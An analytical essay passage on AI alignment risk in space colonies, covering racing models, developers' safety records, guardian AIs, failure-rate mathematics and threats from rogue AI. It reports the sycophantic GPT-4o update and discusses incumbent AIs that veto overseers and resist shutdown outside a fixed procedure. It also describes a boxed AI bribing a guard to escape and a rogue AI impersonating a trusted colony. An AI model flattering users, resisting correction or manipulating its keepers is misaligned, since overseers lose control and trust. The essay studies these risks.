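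If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or, if that is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Extra rivals raise it because each team is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by making its own AI more dangerous.

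If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would benefit from taking more risk to overtake it. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The formulas for the three versions give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

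| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk, unless teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

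Five mining towns on one moon might each build an AI from the same Earth manuals. This inherited knowledge would change μ in two opposite ways. If the manuals reduce the time safety takes, skipping it saves less time, which has the same effect as a higher μ. If safety took a sixth as much time, the chance of disaster for five towns that know each other's capabilities would fall from 67% to 19%. But towns with the same manuals will probably be about equally capable, which lowers μ again.

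Secrecy would be difficult too, because a large computing centre on an airless moon gives off heat that anyone can detect. Enmity could be stronger or weaker, since towns that share an air supply have good reason to cooperate but can't get away from a neighbour they fear. Armstrong and colleagues think that merging teams is the most helpful way to reduce their number. A young colony with a few thousand people might have only one project, in which case there would be no race.

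These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, but real teams may well think their project is safer than it is. The model's race also ends with the first AI, but in a colony the losing towns might carry on unless the winner's AI stopped them. Still, the model shows that the failure rate per build can stay high even when everyone has the solution, if using it takes extra time and a rival is close.

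### Whether developers use the safety methods they have

The companies now building the most advanced AI give some idea of how rivals treat published safety knowledge. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven independent reviewers graded nine of these companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic did best with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than D+ on preparation for extreme risks from future AI, and six got an F.

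The weaker companies could have copied much of what they lacked. Five companies had published frameworks for handling dangerous abilities, but the other four had none. No company had run controlled experiments to measure how much its flagship model could help people cause harm. Mistral, which builds its defence business around European sovereignty, came last. Wanting one's own AI for political reasons evidently doesn't ensure careful habits, although one example isn't enough to show that the two usually conflict.

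The leading AI companies also behaved roughly as the racing model predicts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits, and some now made their precautions depend on what competitors did.

Reviewers based the grades mostly on public documents, so a secretive company can look careless. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This indicator measures agreement with a policy more than safety practice.

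An OpenAI update to GPT-4o shows more directly how a company can fail to use what it knows. The update, released in April 2025, made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers already knew the problem well, and in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google had shown that a little extra training on artificial examples reduced one form of it. OpenAI's own guidelines told its models not to flatter people. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy before the release, though some testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because users in its trials seemed to like the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

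This failure was mild and OpenAI could reverse it, but a colony could not do the same with a rogue agent. Settlers would presumably be more careful with their own lives at stake. They might also have better methods than today's companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called those companies' plans for controlling far more capable AI "entirely inadequate". A company that skips unproven precautions might still adopt one that had already worked on another planet.

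Outside pressure also seems to help. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Five towns with no common government would have nobody to set such deadlines.

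## Whether an AI already in place would prevent new failures

The five mining towns would be in much less danger if an aligned superintelligence already ran their moon. An incumbent AI is an aligned system already established in a colony when somebody there tries to make another. Almost every later colony could have one to help, unlike the people building the first superintelligence on Earth. This possibility is the strongest reply to the claim that each colony faces the alignment problem again.

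### How an incumbent changes the next build

If the settlers want a new AI, the AI already in place could build it for them or check their work, with far more skill than any human team. If one town pushed ahead recklessly with its own AI, the existing one could cut the power to the town's computers.

An AI already in place would also remove much of the reason to be reckless. In the racing model, teams skip precautions because the first to build a powerful AI wins everything. A settlement that could not overtake the existing AI would gain little by finishing its own a month before its neighbours.

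*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by an alignment researcher, describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with this job on Earth. The United States and China might build it together, mainly to keep the peace. Other superintelligences would be the biggest threat to peace, so it would either block any training run that might produce one or audit the result, perhaps supervising the whole training process. Countries would probably resent a fixed limit on their own AI, so the researcher wants the watchman to keep improving itself, which would let it safely allow more capable systems.

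The alignment problem returns each time a colony's AI is redesigned, because the successor can be misaligned. An AI that stays an exact copy avoids this risk, but it has to keep everyone else from building a more capable AI for as long as the colony lasts. This restriction would matter less if the founders waited until their AI was close to the best that physics allows.

### What the reply requires

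The incumbent AI has to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, and somebody has to start it. A young colony may not have a computer large enough to run it, but training an AI usually takes far more computing than running one copy, so such a colony couldn't train a rival either. Settlers who start the incumbent as soon as they can should therefore have it running long before anyone can build a competitor.

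The AI already in place then has to stay stronger than any newcomer. Its head start helps, because a rival would have to overtake it with a fraction of the colony's resources. Near the limits of technology, a newcomer might be just as intelligent but would still have fewer machines. Greater resources would not be enough if a small attacker can destroy a much larger defender, as Stone believes. In that case the AI would have to catch every dangerous project before it was finished.

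Detection is therefore important, and the most developed thinking about it is also about Earth. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It was published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how each country would check that the other wasn't cheating. Only a few factories can make AI chips, and most of the chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

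A colony's incumbent AI would have an easier start, because it could count every chip from the day the first factory opened. But Alexander argues that such monitoring eventually fails because chips and training methods improve. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding one. The scenario avoids this by having the work finished within a few decades, whereas a colony's incumbent would have to keep watching for thousands of years.

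As an invented example, suppose it takes 10% of a colony's chips to train a dangerous AI, and a group of rebels can hide 1.5%. If better methods halve the requirement every two years, the hidden chips will be enough in less than six years. But the danger also depends on how much the incumbent AI has improved by then. An AI that could have defeated the incumbent in year one may be no threat in year six if the incumbent has improved just as quickly. The incumbent probably would have kept pace, since it would be doing most of the colony's research and would know about the better methods first.

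Detection also depends on where the incumbent AI is allowed to look. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* raises the possibility that a defensive AI will answer to a police force or government with no mandate to go into space. A hostile AI that escaped there could grow stronger unopposed. A colony's incumbent might likewise have authority over one inhabited moon but not over the thousands of asteroids around the same star.

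Finally, the incumbent needs permission to refuse orders.

### Whose orders it follows

Suppose a neighbouring moon is arming itself, and the colony's elected council orders its existing AI to help train a military AI in six months, with half the usual tests. If the existing AI is obedient, it can warn the council and propose a safer schedule, but it has to help if the council insists. Its skill will then make the new AI more powerful than one the council could have trained alone.

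Having a perfectly aligned AI in place is not enough to prevent new failures. The AI must also be willing to refuse its overseers' orders. But if it does refuse, the settlers no longer fully govern themselves, and they may have traveled several light years to escape that kind of authority.

*AI 2040* suggests a compromise. Alexander explains that once people are very certain their AIs are aligned, they hand the AIs what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". A president still makes the daily decisions, but if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles refuses. A colony could divide power the same way. Its council would set taxes, run the schools and build most kinds of AI as it liked, while the incumbent AI could veto any new AI that might overpower it.

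It would be hard to limit a veto over dangerous AI, which can easily spread to chip factories, power stations and starships. Somebody also has to decide whether a new crop-planning system is dangerous. For the watchman on Earth, the alignment researcher suggests a panel of people or AIs that would work like a court, or an instruction to predict what a particular panel would agree on. One commenter doubts this would work, because powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when such judges were available. Settlers facing a superintelligence might have no choice but to defer, though that would do little to settle the political question of who should decide.

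A veto also makes the incumbent harder to correct. If settlers can't overrule the incumbent or switch it off, it differs from a rogue agent only in being aligned, and they can't be completely sure that it is. An AI that is corrigible in Christiano's sense avoids this problem by accepting its overseers' corrections. But a reckless council could then order it to give up the veto.

The alignment researcher proposes fixing a procedure in advance. The incumbent AI would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless they followed that procedure. The procedure should be difficult and might require the agreement of all the major powers. The rules shouldn't name the United States or China, because they may not matter in a hundred years. A colony might require a council vote, two referendums and a ten-year wait. That would stop a panicked council but still let the settlers remove an AI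 that most of them had come to distrust. It wouldn't stop a majority that remained reckless for ten years, and it would work only if the AI was sound enough to obey the procedure.

### Forethought's guardian

Forethought's guardian AI resolves the conflict in favour of prevention, but only for a few kinds of harm. Forethought credits the idea to earlier writers and quotes a sentence from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*. The quoted sentence suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a superintelligence that stops the colony from seizing space resources belonging to others. Its concern is property, as is that of much of the debate about the supplement. For instance, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to letting people sell their shares of distant galaxies.

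Forethought gives the guardian a larger job, in which it would keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody in the colony could defeat it. It might have to monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences to keep that advantage. It would make sure that each new superintelligence was either aligned to it or unable to interfere with it. The guardian or a trusted delegate would probably also audit how settlers used their computers. No ship could leave for another star without a copy of the guardian on board.

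The guardian's job is much easier than it first appears because it can check that a new superintelligence can't interfere, instead of checking that it is aligned. Checking alignment means judging the superintelligence's aims, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Checking that it can't interfere requires only limits on its hardware and on the machines it controls, so the guardian could approve it without understanding its aims. The hardest part of the successor problem was that an AI designing its own successor usually has to approve something stronger than itself, which the guardian never has to do.

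However, neither test checks whether the new AI is aligned with the settlers. An AI could be far too weak to threaten the guardian but still able to kill everyone in a town. Forethought wants the guardian to enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical suffering. Otherwise settlers would govern themselves. That code doesn't clearly oblige the guardian to rescue settlers from an AI that they built badly. The watchman proposed for Earth has broader duties, since it would also prevent genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, though it would leave individual murders to the police. Under Forethought's code, colonies could still have alignment failures, and the guardian would mainly keep those failures from threatening other stars.

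### What Forethought worries about

Forethought's first concern is that the guardian could make a bad set of rules permanent. Rules that are too broad could block moral and social progress, and people will find ways around rules that are too narrow. For example, a limit on the number of chips in a training run would barely restrict settlers who had invented a computer without chips.

The guardians could accept new rules from a legitimate authority, perhaps after a vote across all the colonies. But new rules would take years to reach even the nearest stars, and as the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually receive no messages at all. Forethought doesn't expect the guardians to need many updates about ways to destroy the universe, because scientists will probably have worked out the physics before anyone leaves. It's less obvious that they will have thought of every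 kind of AI somebody might build.

Waiting would help with this, and Forethought suggests delaying expansion until technology is nearly mature. A reader of Forethought's essay proposes using the delay for experiments. People would increase their resources about tenfold, see what went wrong, and then do it again, all inside the solar system. By the time they left for other stars, they would know much more about the failures a guardian has to prevent.

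Another drawback is surveillance. The guardian has to notice attempts to build superweapons, launch starships or disable its own monitoring, which might mean watching every large industrial site in the star system. Forethought hopes that this will be enough, without surveillance of individuals. Whether it is enough to prevent dangerous AI depends on how much hardware such a system needs. If a few computers were sufficient, the guardian would have to monitor places as small as basements.

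Forethought doesn't think anyone should trust a present-day government with this power. It expects that people will eventually be able to prove that an AI enforces only a narrow code, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal if they can't. So the proposal depends on a kind of proof that doesn't exist yet for any large neural network.

Forethought suggests that the guardians could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other, since a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. It admits that this would do nothing to prevent suffering inside a galaxy. The settlers would also lose whatever protection the guardian had given them against new AI.

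### One design or many

Forethought also worries that identical guardians would share any bug, and each would be the most powerful thing in its colony. Using different designs would avoid a shared bug, but each additional design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independent of the others. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony has a flawed guardian. With ten designs, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is flawed, but almost no chance that all ten are. Forethought takes the risk of even one flawed design seriously because it fears that one unguarded star system could destroy all the others. If the damage stayed local, ten designs would be the better choice.

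A third option is to mix designs within each colony. The alignment researcher suggests dividing the watchman on Earth into several systems, with one to decide what to do, one to check that the decision follows the rules, and one to carry it out. Or there could be an American watchman and a Chinese one, each overseeing the other's side. A colony could have three guardians of different designs and let any two overrule the third. With the same 1% chance of a flaw in each, the chance that two or more are flawed is about 0.03%.

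This would work only if no guardian were strong enough to defeat the other two together. The guardians would also need a way to settle honest disagreements, such as whether a new AI is safe. The 0.03% figure holds only if their flaws are independent, which is doubtful if the same people design all three with the same methods. Even so, three guardians in each colony look safer than one, and they make Forethought's trade-off less severe.

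### Stone's assumption about new civilisations

Stone's argument that one misaligned superintelligence could ruin everyone assumes that new civilisations can arise independently of the aligned AI. But *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* proposes a remedy much like Forethought's, an aligned superintelligence that observes everything in the galaxy and prevents new superintelligences from emerging. Because messages are slow, it would probably consist of many separate systems acting together. Stone wants it to be impossible to overthrow or avoid and able to recognise every route to a galactic disaster, and admits that this sounds very authoritarian. Both Stone and Forethought want such a system in place before settlers leave for the stars.

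A colony's distance from Earth doesn't make it independent of an AI already in the colony. Over ten thousand years, settlers could change their language, religion and even species until they had nothing in common with Earth, while the AI kept running in the same star system. If people build an aligned superintelligence first and put it on every ship that could found a colony, no human civilisation will arise out of its reach unless something goes wrong.

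The most obvious exception is a ship that leaves before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to send with it. Stone points out that a later, faster ship could probably overtake it. At 1% of the speed of light, a ship needs about 424 years to reach the nearest star. A second ship that left 300 years later at half the speed of light would arrive more than a century before the first, with plenty of time to set up a guardian.

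Catching up is much harder once the early settlers have fast ships. Suppose they send out a probe at 90% of the speed of light, and a guardian follows a hundred years later at 99%. The guardian will take a thousand years to catch the probe, 990 light years from where they started. By then the probe could have founded many colonies if it stopped along the way to build copies of itself. Forethought therefore wants guardians in place by the time the first probe that could win a race for space leaves, although it would let slower probes go without one if they posed no such threat. Settlers might also refuse to accept a late guardian and be strong enough to keep it out. Stone recognises that the early colonies might be easier to defend than to attack.

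A group could also break away after a guardian has arrived. Forethought's rule that no ship leaves without a copy of the guardian is meant to prevent this, so the group would have to build and launch a starship in secret or disable the copy during the journey. Both are unlikely against a far more intelligent guardian that is watching for them. But if the AI already in place is an ordinary obedient one, breaking away is easy, because settlers who distrust it can order it to shut down or leave it behind. If a founding civilisation gives its colonies this freedom, some of them will build their own AI without supervision.

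The other exception is when the guardian fails. If a war destroyed its computers, the settlers could restart it from a stored copy or request a new one from another star, but only if they wanted it back. A hidden flaw would be worse, because the guardian might overlook an unfamiliar kind of AI, which could then grow too strong to stop. Or the guardian might itself be misaligned. The colony would then have a rogue AI even though nobody had built a new one, and the settlers would be unable to stop it because it had prevented them from building anything strong enough.

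## How the chances combine across many colonies

A guardian AI that missed only one dangerous project in a million would keep almost any single colony safe. But a settled galaxy might have many millions of these projects, so the risk across all colonies depends on how many projects there are and whether the guardians all miss the same kinds.

### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the per-build failure rate, so that a build succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the colonies make N builds between them, and no result affects any other, all N succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

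1 − (1 − p)^N

The total chance passes 99% when (1 − p)^N falls below 0.01. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so taking logarithms gives N ≈ 4.6/p. If p is one in a million, the total chance is 63% after a million builds and reaches 99% after about 4.6 million.

Stone's argument in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* relies on a graph of this curve, adapted from a 2025 talk by the philosopher Toby Ord on long-range forecasting. Stone says the chance of at least one failure rises in proportion to the number of actors. That is nearly right while the chance is small, since doubling the number of builds raises a 1% chance to 1.99%, but the curve then flattens. The average number of failures, N × p, keeps rising in proportion to the number of builds.

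Ord replied to Stone's post that if 100 billion star systems could each set off a disaster that nobody can defend against, the galaxy would face 100 billion centuries' worth of a single system's risk every century. To hold the total to about 1% a century, each system would have to keep its own risk to one in ten trillion a century. Ord thinks humanity might get its risk down to 1% a century without too much trouble, but he is less sure that one in ten trillion is possible.

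N could be smaller than the number of people or settlements. Ord doubts that doubling the population of a well-governed star system would double its risk, though doubling the number of independently governed systems might. He also suggests that nearly all settlements could be types that can't endanger the galaxy, such as uncrewed energy stations, low-tech utopias, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants can't affect the outside. This would cut N enormously, although somebody would still have to align the machines that run the virtual worlds.

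### A million colonies

The chances of failure combine very differently for the four ways of getting an AI. In an example with invented numbers, 1% of a million colonies attempt a fresh build, and each build has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Ten of these 10,000 builds would be expected to fail, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%. Reducing that chance to about 1% would require a failure rate of about one in a million per build.

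The settlers could reach that total without building safer AI if each colony had an incumbent AI that stopped 999 out of every 1,000 failures. But this works only if the incumbents miss different failures. If there is also a 5% chance that all of them would miss failures in the kind of AI the settlers are building, the total goes back up to about 6%.

The other 990,000 colonies run exact copies of one inherited AI, and there is a 5% chance that the original has a flaw that eventually ruins every copy. The chance of any failure from this flaw is therefore 5%, and would be the same with a billion copies. If each copy instead had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one failure would be practically certain with only a hundred copies.

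The exact copies look much safer than the fresh builds on this measure, but much worse if we count lost colonies. The shared flaw has a 5% chance of destroying all 990,000 colonies and otherwise destroys none, so the average loss is 49,500 colonies, compared with ten for the fresh builds.

Sharing a flaw changes the chance of at least one failure but not the average number of failures. Suppose the 10,000 fresh builders never make mistakes of their own but all follow one manual with a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a fatal error. The average is still ten failures, but the chance of at least one drops from 99.995% to 0.1%. Real builders would face both shared and independent risks, since a colony can follow a sound manual badly.

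Forks also combine the two kinds. Each fork can inherit a flaw from the original, with probability c, and its own retraining can fail, with probability p. For N forks, each retrained once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^N

With c at 5%, p at one in a million and 100,000 forks, this comes to 14%. Better retraining alone could not bring the chance below 5%, and with a perfect original it would still be almost 10%.

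The risk from successor AIs depends on who redesigns them. If 1,000 colonies each take their AI through 20 redesigns, and each redesign has a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, the 20,000 redesigns have an 86% chance of producing at least one failure, and the expected number is two. If the founders do all 20 redesigns at home and send every colony the result, the chance of any failure is only 0.2%. The expected loss is still two colonies, because a failure at home would ruin all 1,000. Redesigning at home is much better if one rogue agent could destroy every other colony. If failures stay local, redesigning at home makes a loss much less likely, but any failure would ruin every colony instead of just one.

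### When nobody knows the failure rate

The calculation so far treats p as known, but nobody knows its value. This uncertainty matters a great deal because p could be much the same for every colony. If there is a 50% chance that the founders have solved alignment so well that p is exactly zero, the total risk can't exceed 50%, however many colonies build AI. Ord makes a similar point about the one-in-ten-trillion target. The actual risk has to be that low, but people don't need to be equally certain that they have achieved it.

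An estimate can also spread its weight over many possible rates. Statisticians often do this with the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has an average of 1%, but most of its weight is far lower. It gives a 50% chance that p is below about one in 16,000 and a 33% chance that it is below one in a million. The table compares it with two other views that also average 1%, and shows the chance that no build fails under each.

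| Number of builds | p is exactly 1% | p is either 0 or 2%, equally likely | p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 million | practically 0% | 50% | 31% |
| 1 billion | practically 0% | 50% | 16% |

All three views give the same chance that the first build fails, but very different chances of at least one failure by the millionth. Under the beta distribution, ten times as many builds lower the chance of no failure by only about a fifth. At least one failure becomes 99% likely after 459 builds if the failure rate is exactly 1%, but only after about a billion trillion builds under the beta distribution.

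Ord (2023) explains why in *The Lindy Effect*. Each success is evidence against the higher failure rates, so the estimated risk of the next build falls even though the true rate never changes. The effect lasts only if rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. If p is certainly above some fixed floor, the chance of no failure eventually shrinks as fast as it would with a known rate. A floor is quite plausible for fresh builds, because every colony has to do the work itself and can make mistakes. It is less plausible for exact copies, where nobody builds anything.

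The two forecasters who put the risk of Earth's first build at 10% differ in this way. After Earth's success, the one who thinks alignment is probably easy would put the chance of any failure in the next 1,000 similar builds at about 0.2%. The one who expects a fatal mistake in every tenth project would consider a failure among those builds practically certain.

A record of success can narrow this gap, but only slowly. Ord describes a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace that assumes every possible failure rate is equally likely beforehand. Under this rule, after n successes and no failures, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1/(n + 2). If Earth's one success is the only evidence, that chance is one in three, which mostly reflects the starting assumption. On the same assumption, we would need about 990,000 successes to be 99% sure that the next 10,000 builds will all succeed.

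Engineers who certify safety software have the same difficulty. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the most pessimistic forecast that fits an assessor's beliefs about a program, such as one that protects a nuclear power station. In one of their examples, justifying 99% confidence in the next 46 uses takes 4,602 successes under Laplace's assumption, but 46,861 under their cautious method. Over a very long future, the worst-case chance that the program never fails falls to the lowest probability that it has no faults.

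The same method applies to colonies if each build counts as one use of the program. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that p is zero, a 25% chance that it is above zero but no higher than one in a million, and a 25% chance that it is higher still. A long enough run of successes would rule out the higher rates. But no run could rule out a rate so small that no failure would be expected yet, so the worst-case chance of never failing stays at or below two-thirds. A single failure would reduce that chance to zero, because it would show that p is above zero.

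Salako and Muhammad assume that each use of the program succeeds or fails independently, and they warn that even small departures from this assumption can change the results significantly. Colonies that share manuals, software and ancestors would be far from independent.

### Failure rates that fall with experience

Later builders may do better than earlier ones. Suppose the first build fails with probability p₁, the second with p₂, and so on, with every probability below 1 and the results still independent. In an endless series of builds, at least one failure is certain if and only if these probabilities add up to infinity.

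Because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the chance that the first n builds all succeed is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of their failure rates. That chance goes to zero if S grows without limit. If the total is finite, the rates after some point add up to less than one half. The chance that any of those later builds fails is no more than that sum, so they all succeed with a probability above one half. The earlier builds are finite in number and none is certain to fail, so they also have some chance of all succeeding. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance above zero that no build ever fails.

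Suppose the first build has a 1% failure rate and the nth build has 1% divided by n². The rates add up to about 1.6%, so the chance of any failure never rises above that, however many builds there are. If the nth rate is 1% divided by n instead, the total is infinite and a failure is eventually certain. But the chance is only 13% after a million builds, and it wouldn't reach 99% until about 10^200 builds, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A minimum failure rate matters much more than this eventual certainty. If the rate never drops below one in 100,000, a million builds will produce at least ten failures on average.

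Lessons also take time to travel between colonies. If 10,000 colonies across the galaxy all build AI within the same century, hardly any of them can learn from the others, and they all face roughly the same chance of failure. If the number of builds doubles with each generation of colonies, the failure rate has to more than halve each time, or the expected number of failures will grow without limit. In his reply to Stone, Ord calls this a huge challenge for a civilisation that adds billions of places within a few centuries.

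Accident rates often fall without reaching zero. Flying is far safer than it was in the 1950s, but airliners still crash. Today's AI agents show a similar pattern within a single task. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) discusses Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data on the length of tasks that agents can complete. The longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. In the fitted curves, this risk is roughly proportional to the time worked raised to the power of −0.4.

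The risk per minute falls too slowly for the total to stay finite. If an agent completes tasks of a given length half the time, a constant risk per minute would mean it completes tasks ten times as long only 0.1% of the time. The falling risk raises this to about 6%, but for tasks a hundred times as long, its chance of success is still only about one in 60,000. Newer models had lower risk at every point in a task, but the risk fell at nearly the same rate across models.

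The data also show that ordinary records are a poor guide to extreme reliability. A second type of curve fits the data about equally well, but the two curves give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time. Estimating reliability for a galaxy of colonies would require extrapolating much further beyond the data.

The failure rate can fall even if no colony is learning. Ord points out that the average failure rate of a mixed group drops over time if its weakest members fail first, although no member has become safer. If reckless colonies lose control of their AI early, the failure rate among the survivors will fall, but newly founded colonies would still include as many reckless ones as before.

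### Risk per build and risk per century

A colony that builds only one AI from scratch takes the risk of failure once. Each time settlers retrain or redesign that AI, the resulting fork or successor adds a further risk. If they do this at a steady pace, the risk per build can be converted into a risk per century. If one build in a million fails, a colony that retrains its AI every ten years has about a one-in-100,000 chance of failure each century.

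Exact copies carry a risk every century even if no one builds a new AI, because a running AI can drift as it gains experience. Any other running AI can drift too, and an incumbent may overlook a dangerous project in any century. If each of the 990,000 copies in the million-colony example has an independent one-in-a-million chance per century of drifting into a rogue agent, there would be about one failure per century. Within a thousand years, drift would have caused as many failures as the 10,000 fresh builds, and after a million years it would have caused nearly 10,000. Unlike the risk from a shared flaw, the risk from drift grows with both the number of copies and their age.

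Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, applies the same mathematics to humanity as a whole. With a constant risk r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N, and the average number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. That average is four centuries at a risk of 20% per century and 999 at 0.1%. Thorstad considers the hope that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level, and finds that the timing of the drop matters a great deal. At 20% per century, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten.

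A colony could have a short dangerous period of this kind if it built its AI early and then never changed it. After that, its remaining risk would come from drift and outside threats. Thorstad doubts that settling space would cut the risk to humanity as a whole this sharply, because extra planets help most against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. He cites Ord's estimates that the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century is one in six overall, but only one in 10,000 from natural disasters.

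Ord's reply to Stone includes a simple model that compares this benefit of extra planets with the danger they add. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle any lost planet, so local disasters end civilisation only if they strike every planet in the same century. The risk of civilisation ending is about 10% per century with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63%.

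Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary. The rise in risk after six planets comes entirely from disasters that start on one planet and destroy all the others. Without them, every additional planet would make civilisation safer.

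## What one rogue AI could do to other colonies

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, Ord wrote that misaligned AI and vacuum decay are "almost completely correlated" across planets, meaning that if either strikes one planet, it will probably strike them all and could destroy them. Ord considered risks like war and disease somewhat correlated, so that trouble on one planet makes trouble on the others more likely.

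When one colony loses control of its AI, colonies that don't share its flaw are lost only if the rogue agent can reach and defeat them.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts that Ord's claim may be right about vacuum decay but doubts that it holds for AI. An AI sent as information needs someone to receive and run it. Some groups will have settled a planet to get away from everyone else, for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and they would work hard to prevent contact. Rendall admits that their isolation would be imperfect. Even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century couldn't stop people from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at getting someone to listen. But even if only a minority of colonies stayed isolated, a great many people could still have a long future.

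A commenter on Rendall's essay replied that a hostile AI doesn't need settlers to receive its signals, because sending an automated killer probe is far easier than sending a colony. Settlers who refuse to listen for signals could still be attacked by a probe.

### Infection by message

*Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) considers a message from aliens, but its argument applies to any sender that the receiver can't trust. People can print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper, so only its meaning can do harm. But a long technical message may well be compressed, and unpacking it could take billions of steps, too many to carry out by hand, so the receiver would have to run the sender's code to read it.

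Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, even with the obvious precaution of an isolated computer. They imagine one on the Moon, rigged with fusion bombs, running an AI that came with the message. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, but the cure might turn out to be a design for microscopic robots that nobody understands. One night the AI makes a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. News leaks out, and a public movement demands the AI's release. Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will escape eventually, so anyone who won't accept any risk has to destroy the message.

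The argument that the AI would eventually escape is incomplete, because it assumes that the experiment never ends. Researchers who run the AI for a week and then set off the bombs face only a week's risk. Hippke and Learned judge the risk to be very small and the possible benefit very large. They don't recommend destroying messages, and they "strongly encourage" people to read whatever arrives.

A colony would be better protected than their guards in one way, since its own superintelligence could read the message first. But it would also have more reason to trust the sender. Suppose another colony, twelve light years away, has shared research and software with its neighbours for six hundred years, and then loses control of its AI. The AI has the colony's encryption keys and all its past messages to imitate. Its first message looks like any other, and no warning can overtake it, because nothing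 travels faster than radio.

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, expects defenders to win at hacking between advanced AI civilisations, because the mathematics of cryptography has so far strongly favoured them. Cryptography can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but this doesn't help much when the genuine sender is a rogue AI.

If colonies run the same inherited AI, a rogue agent in one colony could also start an exact copy of its neighbours' AI, try millions of messages on it, and send them the one that works. The neighbours' AIs would have built up different memories, so the message might fail with most of them but could still succeed with a few.

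The safest rule would be for colonies to accept only material they can read without running it, such as plain text and simple images. Hippke and Learned suggest the same limit for humanity's own broadcasts, to avoid frightening whoever receives them. Text can still mislead people, but it can't take over a computer by itself. However, colonies would have to give up software from other stars, and a new settlement could no longer receive its AI by radio. If every colony had a guardian AI, colonies would also have to be just as suspicious of any channel for updating the guardians' rules.

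### Probes that arrive late

A self-replicating probe lands on an asteroid, mines it and builds copies of itself. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone could not think of any defence against such a probe if it could study a colony's defences and redesign itself to beat them. Stone took the basic scenario from the novelist Charles Stross, who imagined a civilisation releasing a single probe programmed to multiply and fire lasers at any planet with signs of technology.

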